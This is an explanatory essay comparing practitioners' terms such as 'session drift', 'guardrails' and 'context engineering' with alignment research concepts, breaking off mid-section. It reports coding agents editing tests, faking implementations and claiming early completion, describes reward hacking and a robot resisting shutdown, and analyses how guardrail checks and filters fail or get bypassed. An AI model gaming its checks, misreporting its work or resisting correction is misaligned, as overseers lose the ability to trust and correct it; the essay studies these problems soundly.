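# How AI practitioners' terms correspond to alignment research concepts

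## The research concepts and what counts as rediscovering them

AI practitioners are the people who build, deploy, secure and sell AI systems. In recent years they have developed a vocabulary for keeping those systems under control, with terms such as guardrails, context engineering and agent intent. Alignment researchers study the related problem of how to get an AI system to do what people want, and how to keep it open to correction when it doesn't. Most of their terms are older, including corrigibility, reward hacking, and outer and inner alignment, although "alignment" and "safety" have shifted in meaning as more people used them. Many practitioner terms resemble research terms. Practitioners may have found the same problems on their own or learned of them from researchers, or both groups may have inherited them from an older discipline.

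A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs software with little supervision. Programmers often judge its work by running tests, short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. Sometimes the agent cheats by editing the tests instead of fixing the code. The programmer Kjetil J.D. (2026), in *Tip #37*, calls this "session drift" and says that in long sessions the agent starts modifying tests, claiming too early that it has finished, and ignoring constraints. Kjetil J.D. advises treating drift as a signal to restart with a tighter task.

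In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes much the same behaviour and calls it reward hacking. It observed models raising their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code, or by getting hold of an existing implementation. METR had already tried the tasks on people and AI agents to make sure that the instructions were clear and the tasks hard to cheat on, so it is hard to attribute the behaviour to a badly worded request. The programmer and the evaluators agree about what the agent does but disagree about why, and therefore about what to do next.

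### One robot, several failures

The research terms are easiest to tell apart with a single example, such as the fictional office-cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and sorts them by where in the process things went wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective, or may know the right one but find it impractical to check often. The objective may also be right while the learning goes wrong, for instance because the training data are poor.

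Suppose the designers reward the robot for every minute in which its camera shows no dirt. The robot could clean the floor, but it could collect the same reward by switching off its camera or covering the mess with something opaque. Amodei and colleagues call this reward hacking, where the objective has an easy solution that formally maximises it but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". They also describe a robot that hides whenever people are around so that nobody can tell it about new messes.

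Specification gaming is a near synonym of reward hacking but covers more cases. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind defined it in 2020, in *Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity*, as behaviour that meets the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. A specification can be any statement of what a system should do, such as a prompt, a policy document or a set of tests. "Reward hacking" fits best where the objective is a training reward or a test score, which is why METR could use the term for coding agents.

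A side effect is a different failure because the robot does clean the floor. It knocks over a vase on the way, since the shortest path runs through the vase and the reward covers only dirt. Amodei and colleagues point out that an objective about one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but nobody can list every breakable thing in an office.

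The obvious general remedy is to penalise change, but a good penalty is hard to define. A penalty on the distance *d*(*sᵢ*, *s*₀) between the office's current state *sᵢ* and its starting state *s*₀ discourages the robot from breaking vases, but it also gives the robot a reason to resist every other change, including those that people make. A better penalty compares the future under the robot's actual behaviour with the future under a passive policy, in which the robot stands still. This factors out changes the robot did not cause. But standing still is not always harmless, since a robot carrying a heavy box cannot safely stop halfway. The result also depends on how the designer represents the office, because a spinning fan can count as a constant object or as one that changes all the time.

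The same paper introduced scalable oversight, the problem of supervising work that takes too much time or effort to check every time. In its example, the robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers but put aside stray phones. It can ask people in the office about doubtful cases, but it cannot ask about every object, so it has to learn the right behaviour from occasional answers.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues named two of the places where a failure can begin. Outer alignment means that a system that did perfectly on its objective would do what its designers want. The reward for seeing no dirt fails this test, because a system can earn a perfect score by covering its lens. Inner alignment means that the trained system actually pursues the objective it was trained on.

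Inner alignment can fail even when the reward is right. Suppose a robot is rewarded for removing dirt, which floor sensors measure accurately, but is trained in offices where crumbs happen to lie only under desks. It may learn to scrub under desks, and nobody notices because this earns full reward in training. When the designers move it to a factory with a filthy floor and a few spotless desks, it still scrubs under the desks. It does so skilfully, so the failure is not plain incompetence. A better reward would not have helped, though more varied training offices might have. The 2019 paper was chiefly about trained systems that themselves search for ways to meet an internal objective, but later writers have often used "inner alignment" more loosely.

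The idea of outer alignment predates the term. Amodei and colleagues had already described objectives that lead to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", and Hubinger's later definition of outer alignment relies on almost the same limiting case. One version of that definition explained outer alignment in terms of intent alignment and intent alignment in terms of outer alignment, until a reader pointed out the circularity.

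Intent alignment comes from Paul Christiano, whose post *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The definition covers motives but not knowledge or skill. In Christiano's example, an assistant that buys apples because it believes H likes them, when H prefers oranges, is mistaken but still aligned. A robot that throws out a pile of papers because it takes them for rubbish is also intent-aligned. A robot that covers its lens while knowing that its operator wants a clean floor is not.

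Christiano admitted that the definition was extremely imprecise, since it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine. He rejected the idea that a system tries to do whatever its designers optimised it for, because evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans do not generally aim at it. Hubinger and colleagues named this gap between the training objective and the learned aim a year later. The post uses only the word "aligned"; Christiano used the term "intent alignment" in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021).

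Corrigibility concerns whether an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off. Suppose somebody notices the robot's covered lens and reaches for the off switch. A robot that earns reward for every dirt-free minute earns nothing once it is off, so a sufficiently capable one has a reason to keep people away from the switch. In October 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a paper on this problem by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), a corrigible system goes along with whatever its creators see as a correction, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. The paper is usually dated 2015 because it went to a workshop at a conference that year. Robert Miles had suggested the term in May 2014.

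The formal problem was to find a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, that makes an agent shut down safely when someone presses a button. The agent must have no incentive to prevent the press or cause it, and it must pass the same behaviour on to any subsystem it builds. These demands are in tension, because the agent will guard the button if shutdown scores too low and press it itself if shutdown scores too high. None of the proposals in the paper satisfied every demand.

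Corrigibility is separate from having the right objective. A robot with the flawed camera reward can still accept being switched off, which may protect the office from damage.

### Merton on finding things twice

By the time coding agents were in wide use, researchers had already named most of these failures. Whether practitioners rediscovered them is the kind of question sociologists of science have long studied. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, used "multiples" for similar discoveries that scientists make independently. Some multiples are simultaneous, and others are rediscoveries, in which a scientist finds what someone else had found years before because the earlier report got lost in the mass of scientific communication.

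The proposed explanation is that social conditions make a discovery nearly inevitable, whoever makes it. Knowledge and tools accumulate, and enough investigators turn to the same problem, either because society needs an answer or because the science has reached that point. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 cases of multiple discovery in 1922, and Merton and Elinor Barber later examined 264 closely. The hypothesis itself has been reached independently several times. Merton found its main ingredients in Francis Bacon, some 350 years earlier, and counted Macaulay, Engels and Einstein among the people who had since come upon it.

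Merton had stated the idea most boldly in 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post on Merton's work, quotes the hypothesis "that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that appear to have a single discoverer. John Hedley Brooke summarises the argument that the apparent exceptions are multiples that someone forestalled by publishing first, and that if Darwin had not made his discovery, someone else would have. In this form the thesis is hard to test, because a discovery with one known author supports it as readily as a discovery with five. Merton is more careful in the 1963 paper, where he says that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has identified well, and that historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many others worked on it and failed.

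Many programmers now give similar tasks to coding agents built on the same few models, and use tests to measure success. On Merton's account, several of these programmers should run into agents that edit the tests without having read any alignment research. Independent discovery is therefore plausible in general, but we can't infer from this whether a given programmer discovered the problem independently.

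Whether practitioners reached a concept independently matters because independent discovery is evidence. Merton argued that it helps to confirm a discovery when several people make it separately, though he noted that people have also arrived at errors independently. If engineers who had never heard of reward hacking kept running into it, that would be some reason to think that researchers had described a real tendency of these systems rather than just projected their own assumptions onto them. If the engineers had read the research first, the failures they report would still be data, but their choice of the same description would count for less.

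### Four ways for two terms to be related

When a practitioner's term and a research term describe the same problem, the match may have arisen in one of four ways. Practitioners may have rediscovered the problem, which here means they reached it without drawing on the researchers' work. Alternatively, the two terms may share a common source, one group may have borrowed from the other, or one term may be a new label for a known idea.

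Borrowing is the easiest to document. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) addresses how to create agents that behave "in accordance with the user's intentions", and it names the authors whose definitions it builds on, including Amodei and Christiano. Borrowing can also show in the details. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) credits the 2016 paper for its cleaning robot example, but changes the office to a household and the vase to valuable objects, and the robot now blocks its own vision by knocking a towel over itself. Even without the credit, a reader could guess the source, because a second author would be unlikely to independently choose a cleaning robot that both breaks things and blinds itself.

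Terms with a common ancestor can resemble each other just as closely even if the two groups had no contact. Kent Beck, a programmer known for promoting test-driven development, calls AI models genies. He explained on the Feedforward Member Podcast that a genie grants your wishes, but with a catch. *Genie Wants to Leap* describes how coding tools faced with a large restructuring of a program delete tests or fake implementations in order to "succeed". Alignment researchers call this specification gaming. They tell wish stories too, and Stuart Russell has often used King Midas to explain the danger of a badly chosen objective. Beck may have picked up the comparison from researchers, but the folk tale is so widely known that the resemblance alone is weak evidence of contact. Showing a common ancestor requires evidence that both groups knew an older source and that features of both versions come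 from it.

Relabelling differs from borrowing because the people who introduce the new term already hold the idea under another name. The best evidence of this is their own earlier writing. Christiano's post has a postscript about such a change. Christiano had earlier called the problem part of "the AI control problem", following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and changed the term after some people expressed concern about it. According to the postscript, the meaning also changed slightly. Control covers ways of coping with a system whose preferences differ from its operator's, such as locking it in a secure box. Alignment excludes these because it means avoiding the difference in the first place. The sociologist Pitirim Sorokin gave a less charitable account of relabelling. Merton quotes him accusing colleagues of using new terms for old concepts to make the concepts look original. That accusation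 needs evidence of what the colleagues knew, and a similarity between two definitions doesn't provide it.

Independent rediscovery is the hardest of the four to establish, because it is partly a claim that the practitioner did not get the idea from the research. It should therefore count as a hypothesis to test. Good evidence would be a dated record, such as an incident report or an early draft with clumsy provisional names, that shows someone working towards the idea from their own failures before any known exposure to the research. Examples and a breakdown of the problem that differ from those in the research also help. Peculiarities shared with the research count against independence, and so does having worked in a lab where the research term was in daily use.

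A missing citation is weak evidence that someone rediscovered an idea independently. Merton elsewhere described how an idea can become so familiar that people stop citing its source and eventually forget that it had one. An individual can also forget where an idea came from. In 1956 the statisticians W. Allen Wallis and Harry Roberts published a textbook that numbered each table by the page it appeared on. An economist wrote to tell them that Dunlap and Kurtz had done this in a 1932 handbook. Wallis replied that the handbook was almost certainly in his office. He could not recall ever looking inside it, but thought it quite possible that he had seen the numbering there, forgotten it and later "thought of" it himself. Merton calls this cryptomnesia, and because it can happen, even an honest claim to have invented something is not conclusive.

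The people who make such claims also have a stake in them. A vendor with a new product category has a reason to stress how new it is, and a researcher has a reason to see an old paper in it. In Merton and Barber's sample of multiple independent discoveries, 92 per cent of the 36 from before 1700 led to strenuous disputes over priority, as did 33 per cent of those from the first half of the twentieth century. For some pairs of terms, nobody will be able to tell whether the practitioners' term is a rediscovery of the research concept.

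### Four questions for comparing terms

Comparing terms requires looking at their meanings as well as their histories, since terms that share an origin can now differ in meaning, and terms with separate origins can mean nearly the same thing. Four questions help identify the differences: what goes wrong, what the cause is taken to be, whose wishes count, and what remedy the term suggests.

The research definitions disagree about whose wishes count, which makes the question easy to overlook. The corrigibility paper refers to a system's creators, Christiano to its operator, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* to its user. These can all be the same person in a thought experiment about one robot in one office. In a commercial product, one company may train the model, another may build an agent on it, and a customer may give that agent its orders, so an action can serve one of them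 and go against another's wishes. Researchers call the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts its principal, and for most practitioner terms it takes some work to identify the principal.

Applied to the agent that edits its tests, the questions give these answers:

| Question | "Session drift" | "Reward hacking" |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong? | The agent changes tests, stops early and ignores constraints | The model gets a high score without doing the task as intended |
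| Where is the cause? | In a long session with a loosely bounded task | In the gap between the score and the purpose of the task |
| Whose wishes count? | The programmer's | Those of whoever set the task and its scoring |
| What remedy follows? | Restart with a tighter task | Repair or protect the scoring, or change what training rewards |

If session length causes test-editing, it should become more common as a session goes on and mostly disappear after a restart. If the score causes test-editing, it should also occur in short sessions, wherever passing the tests is hard and editing them is easy, and a restart would help only if the new task also kept the agent away from the test files. Both causes could operate together, but a programmer who knows only the term "session drift" has little reason to check the short sessions.

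## Guardrails, from product experiments to language models (2000s to 2026)

Software companies used guardrails in product experiments before they used them with language models. They test product changes with A/B tests, in which software randomly assigns each user to the existing version or to a version with one change, and analysts compare the two groups. The team must choose in advance the measurement that will decide the outcome, called the overall evaluation criterion. A guardrail metric is another measurement that must not get worse, or not by much, while the team improves the main one.

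### The bug that made Bing more money

An experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, shows why one measurement may not be enough. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2012), by Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, reports that a bug gave users very poor search results, yet distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent. Two of the main long-term goals of Bing's executives were to increase its share of all search queries and its revenue per search, and a team that judged the experiment by these goals would have kept the bug.

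People who did not find what they wanted searched again and clicked on more advertisements, because these now compared well with the search results. In the long run they would have preferred a competitor. Kohavi and colleagues liken this to a shop raising its prices, which brings in more money until customers go elsewhere.

To find a better criterion, they split the number of queries into three factors:

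queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

The design of an A/B test fixes the number of users in each group, so the first factor can't be used to compare them. The third, queries per session, is ambiguous, since more queries can mean that people are struggling and fewer can mean that they have given up. For example, if someone visits ten times a month and worse results push them from 2 searches per visit to 2.2, their total rises by 10 per cent, from 20 queries to 22, without any extra visits. The second factor, sessions per user, should go up because satisfied users come back. Kohavi and colleagues made it a key part of Bing's criterion, and recommended raising revenue only where this does not hurt such measures of engagement.

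Amazon had similar trouble with pop-up advertisements. Linden (2012), a former Amazon engineer, recalled that the pop-ups won A/B tests and stayed up for months, until the company could show that they hurt customers' happiness and its own revenue in the long term.

### Improving one measure within limits

By 2017 Microsoft's experimenters had a name for this kind of limit. Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *A Dirty Dozen*, defined guardrail metrics as those that do not clearly indicate a feature's success but that the team does not want to harm significantly. Their example is the time a web page takes to load. Almost any new feature slows a page slightly, so they accept small losses but generally not large ones. In symbols, the team looks for the change *x* that will

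maximise *R*(*x*) subject to *gⱼ*(*x*) ≥ −*εⱼ* for every guardrail *j*.

Here *R*(*x*) is the effect on the main measure, *gⱼ*(*x*) is the effect on guardrail measure *j* (counted so that higher is better), and *εⱼ* is the largest loss the team will accept.

Such limits can change what a team builds. Bing tested advertisements with extra links to parts of the advertiser's site. In *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (2023), Kohavi and Longbotham explain that the links raised revenue but made pages slower and user metrics worse, probably because they took up more space. The team then made room by showing fewer advertisements per query, and the feature still earned tens of millions of dollars a year with no net harm to users.

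A team can only estimate these effects from a sample, so the burden of proof matters. If a team ships every change unless a test finds significant harm, small experiments will let harmful changes through because they rarely detect significant effects. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) explains how Spotify reverses this burden. The test assumes that the guardrail metric has fallen by the full margin *ε*, and a change passes only if the data rule this out. In the rule's basic form, a change ships if at least one success metric improves and every guardrail metric passes. An experiment meant to increase music listening might have podcast listening as a guardrail, so that music does not grow at the expense of podcasts. Clinical trials have long had the same structure, with some endpoints for a drug's efficacy and others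 for its safety.

Every extra guardrail makes it harder for a good change to pass. If five independent tests each have an 80 per cent chance of clearing a harmless change, all five clear it only 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). The team can compensate by planning a larger experiment. Guardrail metrics also raise false alarms. In one experiment on the MSN home page, links opened in a new browser tab, and the page's average loading time appeared to rise by 8.32 per cent. Dmitriev and colleagues found that the page was no slower. Users no longer pressed the back button to return to it, so the average no longer included those quick reloads.

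Partly for this reason, *Sample Ratio Mismatch and Other Trust-Related Guardrail Metrics* (2020), a textbook chapter by Kohavi, Diane Tang and Ya Xu, distinguishes guardrails that protect the business from guardrails that warn when an experiment is unreliable, for example because the two groups are not the planned sizes. According to Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?*, the company rolls back 42 per cent of its experiments after guardrail metrics detect a regression. That page promotes Spotify's own experimentation product, and some of the alarms behind those rollbacks will have been false.

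### Bing's revenue and the robot's camera

Alignment researchers would describe the Bing case as reward misspecification, where the objective favours something its designers do not want. It is a failure of outer alignment, much like rewarding a cleaning robot for seeing no dirt. Kohavi and colleagues published the case four years before Amodei and colleagues described the robot, so they did not borrow the idea from that work. They had predecessors, though, since they list "fitness function", a term from evolutionary computing, among the synonyms for an evaluation criterion, and Dmitriev and colleagues trace management research on how metrics shape behaviour back to at least 1956. Both examples probably draw on the old observation that people who chase a measure can lose sight of what it stands for.

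Product experiments and learning systems differ in who looks for ways to raise the score. At Bing, people designed the changes and used the metric only to help decide which ones to keep. Nobody introduced the bug to raise revenue. A learning system tries many behaviours and repeats those that score well, so it is much more likely to find one that raises *R* and damages something no guardrail measures. As with the robot and the vase, designers can set limits only for things they have thought of. A handful of guardrail metrics may be enough for a few hundred ideas from product teams but far too few for an automated search.

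Some companies are now automating part of this work. *AgentX* (2026) describes an industrial recommender system in which an AI agent judges A/B tests under a "guardrail veto". A change is blocked if a guardrail metric worsens severely and goes to a human reviewer if it worsens moderately, while some metrics are only monitored. The thresholds differ between businesses such as advertising and live streaming. Statisticians are still working on the underlying problem. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) tests methods that may decline to choose any variant, and measures how often the variant they do choose breaks its guardrail. Specifications for AI agents have begun to include similar limits as "health metrics".

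### The word moves to language models

For language models, a guardrail is a check that blocks, alters or escalates a model's inputs, outputs or actions. NVIDIA's open-source toolkit NeMo Guardrails helped establish this sense in 2023. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes the toolkit as a proxy between the user and the model. The design comes from dialogue management, the part of older chatbots that chose the next step in a conversation. NVIDIA's engineers may have known about guardrail metrics, but the metaphor is common enough that they could have chosen the word independently.

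NeMo Guardrails lets developers write rules for how conversations should go. When a message arrives, a language model uses similar examples from a database to write a short, standard description of what the user wants. If the developer has written a rule for that kind of request, the software follows it. Otherwise, the model chooses the next step. The model then writes a reply that fits that step, which for a political question might be to tell the user that the bot cannot answer.

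The toolkit can also use a language model to check whether an incoming message looks malicious and whether a finished reply is harmful. In a test of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with equal numbers of harmful and helpful requests, most of the protection came from the model's own training. It blocked about 93 per cent of the harmful requests without these checks. With both checks, it blocked close to 99 per cent, along with 2 per cent of the helpful ones.

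Rebedea and colleagues call the effects of alignment training "embedded rails", cite the research behind it, and advise against relying on their toolkit alone where safety is at stake. Their guardrails are therefore meant to supplement alignment, and in Christiano's terms they are a form of control.

In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify the inputs and outputs of another model. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that users can specify the categories. Such guard models can answer with the single word "safe" or "unsafe", according to *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024).

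Other writers use "guardrail" more broadly. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) includes instructions, such as a request to avoid harmful content, that a developer puts in the system prompt, the text that comes before every conversation. A model can fail to follow an instruction, and if it does, nothing else blocks the output. *AI Guardrails Demystified*, a guide for security practitioners, extends the word to design and organisational processes. It compares the term to "WAF" (web application firewall) 10 to 15 years ago, which everybody thought they needed without being sure what it was. A buyer who hears that a product has guardrails therefore still doesn't know whether anything will stop a harmful action.

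### One request through four checks

Suppose an airline customer tells a support agent, "Cancel tomorrow's flight and refund me." Developers can place checks at several points between this message and the refund. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) lists input, dialogue, retrieval, execution and output rails among those NeMo Guardrails now supports.

The input check comes first. A guard model classifies the message as non-malicious and lets it through. A message that failed this check would get a fixed refusal and never reach the agent.

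The agent then retrieves the booking and the airline's refund policy. A retrieval check can keep the agent from seeing other passengers' details and can screen retrieved documents for instructions aimed at the agent.

Next, the agent proposes calling the airline's cancellation tool. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples of checks for this stage. Ordinary program code can verify that the ticket belongs to the person asking. It can block every other tool until the customer has logged in, and it can ask the customer to confirm through a fixed dialogue that doesn't involve the model. An airline might also send large refunds to an employee for approval.

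The last check is on the reply. A second model can compare it with the retrieved policy and hold it back if the policy does not support it. The airline can instead show a prewritten cancellation summary with the booking details filled in. This check matters even though the action is already complete, because a wrong reply can also cost the airline money. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misled.

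All four checks enforce the airline's wishes, and some protect the airline from the customer. If the airline's policy is unfair, guardrails that work will apply it reliably.

### Checks that judge and checks that enforce

The guard model at the input is what Hong and colleagues call a neural guardrail, and the code around the cancellation tool is what they call a symbolic one. A neural guardrail has learned from examples to estimate whether something is harmful. It can handle wording that nobody anticipated, but it will sometimes be wrong. A symbolic guardrail tests a stated condition, such as whether the user's name matches the name on the ticket. If the code is correct and every action has to pass through it, it blocks every action that breaks the condition.

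To see how many rules developers could enforce this way, Hong and colleagues examined the requirements for three test agents that worked in airline support, as an in-car assistant and with medical records. Code could enforce 93 of 126 requirements, or 74 per cent, and for 95 per cent of those a simple check was enough. They then ran the agents with the rules only in the prompt, and again with code enforcing them:

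| Agent and model | Tasks that broke an enforceable rule, with rules only in the prompt | Tasks completed, rules only in the prompt | Tasks completed, rules also enforced by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the code in place, the study recorded no violations, because it counted only those the code was there to block. The agents also did not complete fewer tasks. The improvements in task completion in the two airline rows could easily be chance, but those for the in-car assistant and the medical agent were statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that an agent can correct itself when an error message explains why an action failed, whereas an unchecked agent finishes with the wrong result. Newer models than GPT-5 probably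 break fewer rules when the rules are only in the prompt, but they are still not guaranteed to follow all of them.

Sohail and Haider found something similar in their own system, which completed 23 of 25 tasks with its full set of checks and 17 without them. The sample is small, and they did the evaluation themselves. Most usefully, they found two errors that the business application's ordinary permission checks didn't catch. In both, the user had the right to make the change and the request was well formed, but the agent had picked the wrong record. To catch this kind of error, the system has to ask the user which record they mean.

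Code cannot enforce every requirement. One of the airline requirements was that the agent should not offer compensation unless the customer "explicitly asks for it", and someone or something has to judge what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues mention a weaker but more precise substitute that blocks compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce this rule, but it would refuse a customer who writes "I want my money back for the delay" and allow compensation when the agent had coaxed the customer into typing the word. Turning a purpose into a testable condition creates a gap between the two, and the same kind of gap makes specification gaming possible.

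### A million actions

When harmful actions are rare, even a check with a small error rate can stop far more harmless actions than harmful ones. For example, an agent might take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, under a check that catches 95 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly stops 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The check would miss 5 harmful actions and stop 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of the actions it stopped would be harmful. If an employee spent two minutes reviewing each stopped action, the reviews would take about 336 hours.

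NeMo Guardrails was tested on a set of requests of which half were harmful, and about 98 per cent of the requests it blocked were harmful. If the checks blocked harmful and harmless actions at the same rates among the million actions here, they would stop 99 harmful actions and 19,998 harmless ones.

The obvious remedy is a second check, but its value depends on whether it fails in the same places as the first. Suppose it has the same error rates:

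| Arrangement | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 5 | 9,999 |
| Two independent checks, either of which can stop an action | 0.25 on average | About 19,900 |
| Two independent checks that must both object | 9.75 on average | About 100 |
| Two checks that make identical mistakes | 5 | 9,999 |

If the two checks fail independently, the second catches 95 per cent of the 5 harmful actions that the first missed, which leaves 0.25. If they have the same blind spots, the second misses the same 5 and only adds delay. Two guard models trained on similar data will probably fall in between, as will a language model that checks the output of a closely related model. A developer can measure the overlap by running both checks on the same known harmful actions and counting how many get past both. Multiplying the two published error rates only assumes independence.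 A guard model is better paired with code that verifies a ticket's owner than with another guard model, because the code is unlikely to fail for the same reasons.

These figures also hold only if nobody is trying to bypass the filters. People who look for a filter's weak points will succeed more often than its error rate on ordinary traffic suggests.

### The cost to users

Model-based checks usually involve a trade-off between missed harm, false alarms and delay. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) compared commercial guardrails, open-source guardrails and general language models used as judges. It scored each from 0 to 1 on sets of attacks and on sets of harmless requests, some of which looked harmful.

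Microsoft's Azure filter got a perfect score on one set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests and 0.010 on one set of attacks, as one would expect from a filter that rarely flags anything. Amazon's Bedrock filter scored 0.922 on those attacks but only 0.112 on a collection of ordinary prompts. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed to reason step by step, scored 0.986 on the attacks but took more than eight seconds per request, while small classifiers took less than a tenth of a second.

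Kumar and colleagues conclude that any reduction in missed harm must reduce usefulness or usability. Their own results do not support a claim quite that strong. The product of Enkrypt AI, where all five of them work, beat the Guardrails AI product on all ten sets and was also faster, which shows that one guardrail can be better than another. The trade-off is hard to avoid when someone tightens a given filter, because a lower threshold for objecting catches more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones.

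Hong and colleagues found no such trade-off because checking who owns a ticket involves no threshold. If the airline's records are correct, the check stops every cancellation by the wrong person and none by the right one. Developers can therefore reduce the trade-off by using code for the rules they can state exactly and guard models for the rest.

### Arguments over the word

Practitioners disagree about whether "guardrail" is a good name. In June 2026 the British digital agency dxw published the outcome of a staff debate, *Do we need to stop talking about 'AI guardrails'?* Those who wanted to drop the word argued that a motorway barrier is solid and fairly predictable, and people can usually see where it has failed, whereas an AI guardrail may be only a strongly worded instruction in a prompt or a second model checking the first. Clients who hear the word may believe that a bad outcome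 cannot happen, when nobody knows how likely it is.

The other side replied that real guardrails are imperfect too, since people climb over them and they corrode. The word is already in the dictionary and widely used, so campaigning against it would probably waste effort. The staff eventually agreed that the name mattered less than being open with clients about the risks.

The critics have the stronger argument about the word "guardrail", which can make one of the weaker controls sound like one of the stronger ones. Safety engineers commonly rank controls by how little they depend on people behaving well. From best to worst, the controls are removing the hazard, substituting something less dangerous, physical barriers and interlocks, rules and warning signs, and protective equipment. For an agent that might delete a company's database, removal would mean giving the agent no access, and substitution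 might mean giving it a copy. Code that rejects delete commands is a barrier. An instruction not to delete anything is equivalent to a warning sign, but practitioners call it a guardrail too.

Legal scholars have objected to the rigidity that "guardrail" implies, whereas dxw's critics think the word promises more rigidity than AI checks have. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes Not Guardrails*, use "guardrails" for regulations that ban a technology or dictate exactly how developers must build it, such as the European Union's requirements for training data. They argue that these rules are too rigid for AI and prefer a leash, which leaves room to move under supervision.

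The word "guardrail" is unlikely to disappear, so it makes sense to ask what a particular guardrail does. In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski suggest asking which risks the guardrails do not cover, how consistent they are, what evidence shows that they work, and what happens when they fail. All three work for Luminos.AI, an AI governance company that stands to gain if customers want more than filters, but their main example is sound. A chatbot can give misleading medical advice or treat people unequally without using any word that a filter would catch.

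### The objective stays the same

A guardrail can limit the harm from a bad objective without fixing it. If Bing had kept judging experiments by revenue and only blocked those that reduced sessions per user, it would have caught the bug. But judging by revenue would still have rewarded poor search results, and a change that made them only slightly worse might have stayed within the limit. Bing also changed the criterion by making sessions per user a metric to increase.

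The cleaning robot has the same problem. Its designers could add a check that stops it from switching off its camera, but it would still be rewarded for seeing no dirt and could cover the mess instead. The feedback that helped Hong and colleagues' agents could even make the robot's behavior worse. An agent whose objective matches its operator's can use an error message to find a permitted way to do the job, but an agent with a bad objective can use the same message to find a way around the check.

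## Context engineering and what the model is told (2025 to 2026)

An agent works from its instructions, the conversation so far, any documents it has looked up, the output of every tool it has used, and any error messages explaining why an action failed. Practitioners call all of this the model's context. Since the summer of 2025, they have called the work of choosing and maintaining it context engineering.

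### From prompts to contexts

The usual term had been "prompt engineering", the craft of wording a request so that a language model answers it well. In June 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, posted that "context engineering" described the core skill better, because the skill is to supply whatever makes a task "plausibly solvable by the LLM". Andrej Karpathy, who had worked on AI at OpenAI and Tesla, agreed, writing that people think of prompts as short everyday requests, while serious applications depend on "filling the context window with just the right information for the next step".

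Willison (2025), a programmer who quoted both posts, had hoped that "prompt engineering" would catch on in its full sense, but most people took it as "a laughably pretentious term for typing things into a chatbot". He expected "context engineering" to do better because people who hear it guess roughly the right meaning. This is a clear case of relabelling, since everyone involved knew the older term, though the new term also covers more.

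In *The Snowmobile Symptom*, von Csefalvay (2025) thought Karpathy's advice made sense but called the buzzword "more confession than innovation". Von Csefalvay saw prompt engineering as a stopgap and thought smarter models had already made much of it unnecessary.

In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a definition. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes the work as "curating and maintaining the optimal set of tokens" while a model is running. Tokens are the words and fragments of words that a model processes. The engineer looks for the "smallest possible set of high-signal tokens" that makes the desired outcome likely. In symbols, for a given model *M*, the engineer looks for a context *c* that will

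maximise *P*(desired outcome | *M*, *c*)

and prefers a short context to a long one that does equally well. The definition takes the desired outcome as given. It also leaves *M* alone, because a context affects what the model computes for one request and does not change its stored parameters.

Short contexts matter because, according to Anthropic, language models become gradually less precise as the context grows. Anthropic gives two reasons for this. A model relates every token to every other token, which makes *n*² pairs for *n* tokens, so a context ten times as long has a hundred times as many pairs. Models also see more short texts than long ones in training. Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) had already studied this decline in *Context Rot* for Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications and so stands to benefit from the finding.

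### One agent, several turns

*Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (Willison, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, Willison gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, a screenshot of a dialog box with a stray scrollbar. Willison asked it to look for the cause in the program's dependencies, the outside code it relies on, and then left the computer.

The first request to the model contained much more than that one sentence. Claude Code adds a system prompt, descriptions of the available tools, and any standing notes the programmer keeps in a file called CLAUDE.md. All of this has to fit into the context window, the most text the model can take in at once.

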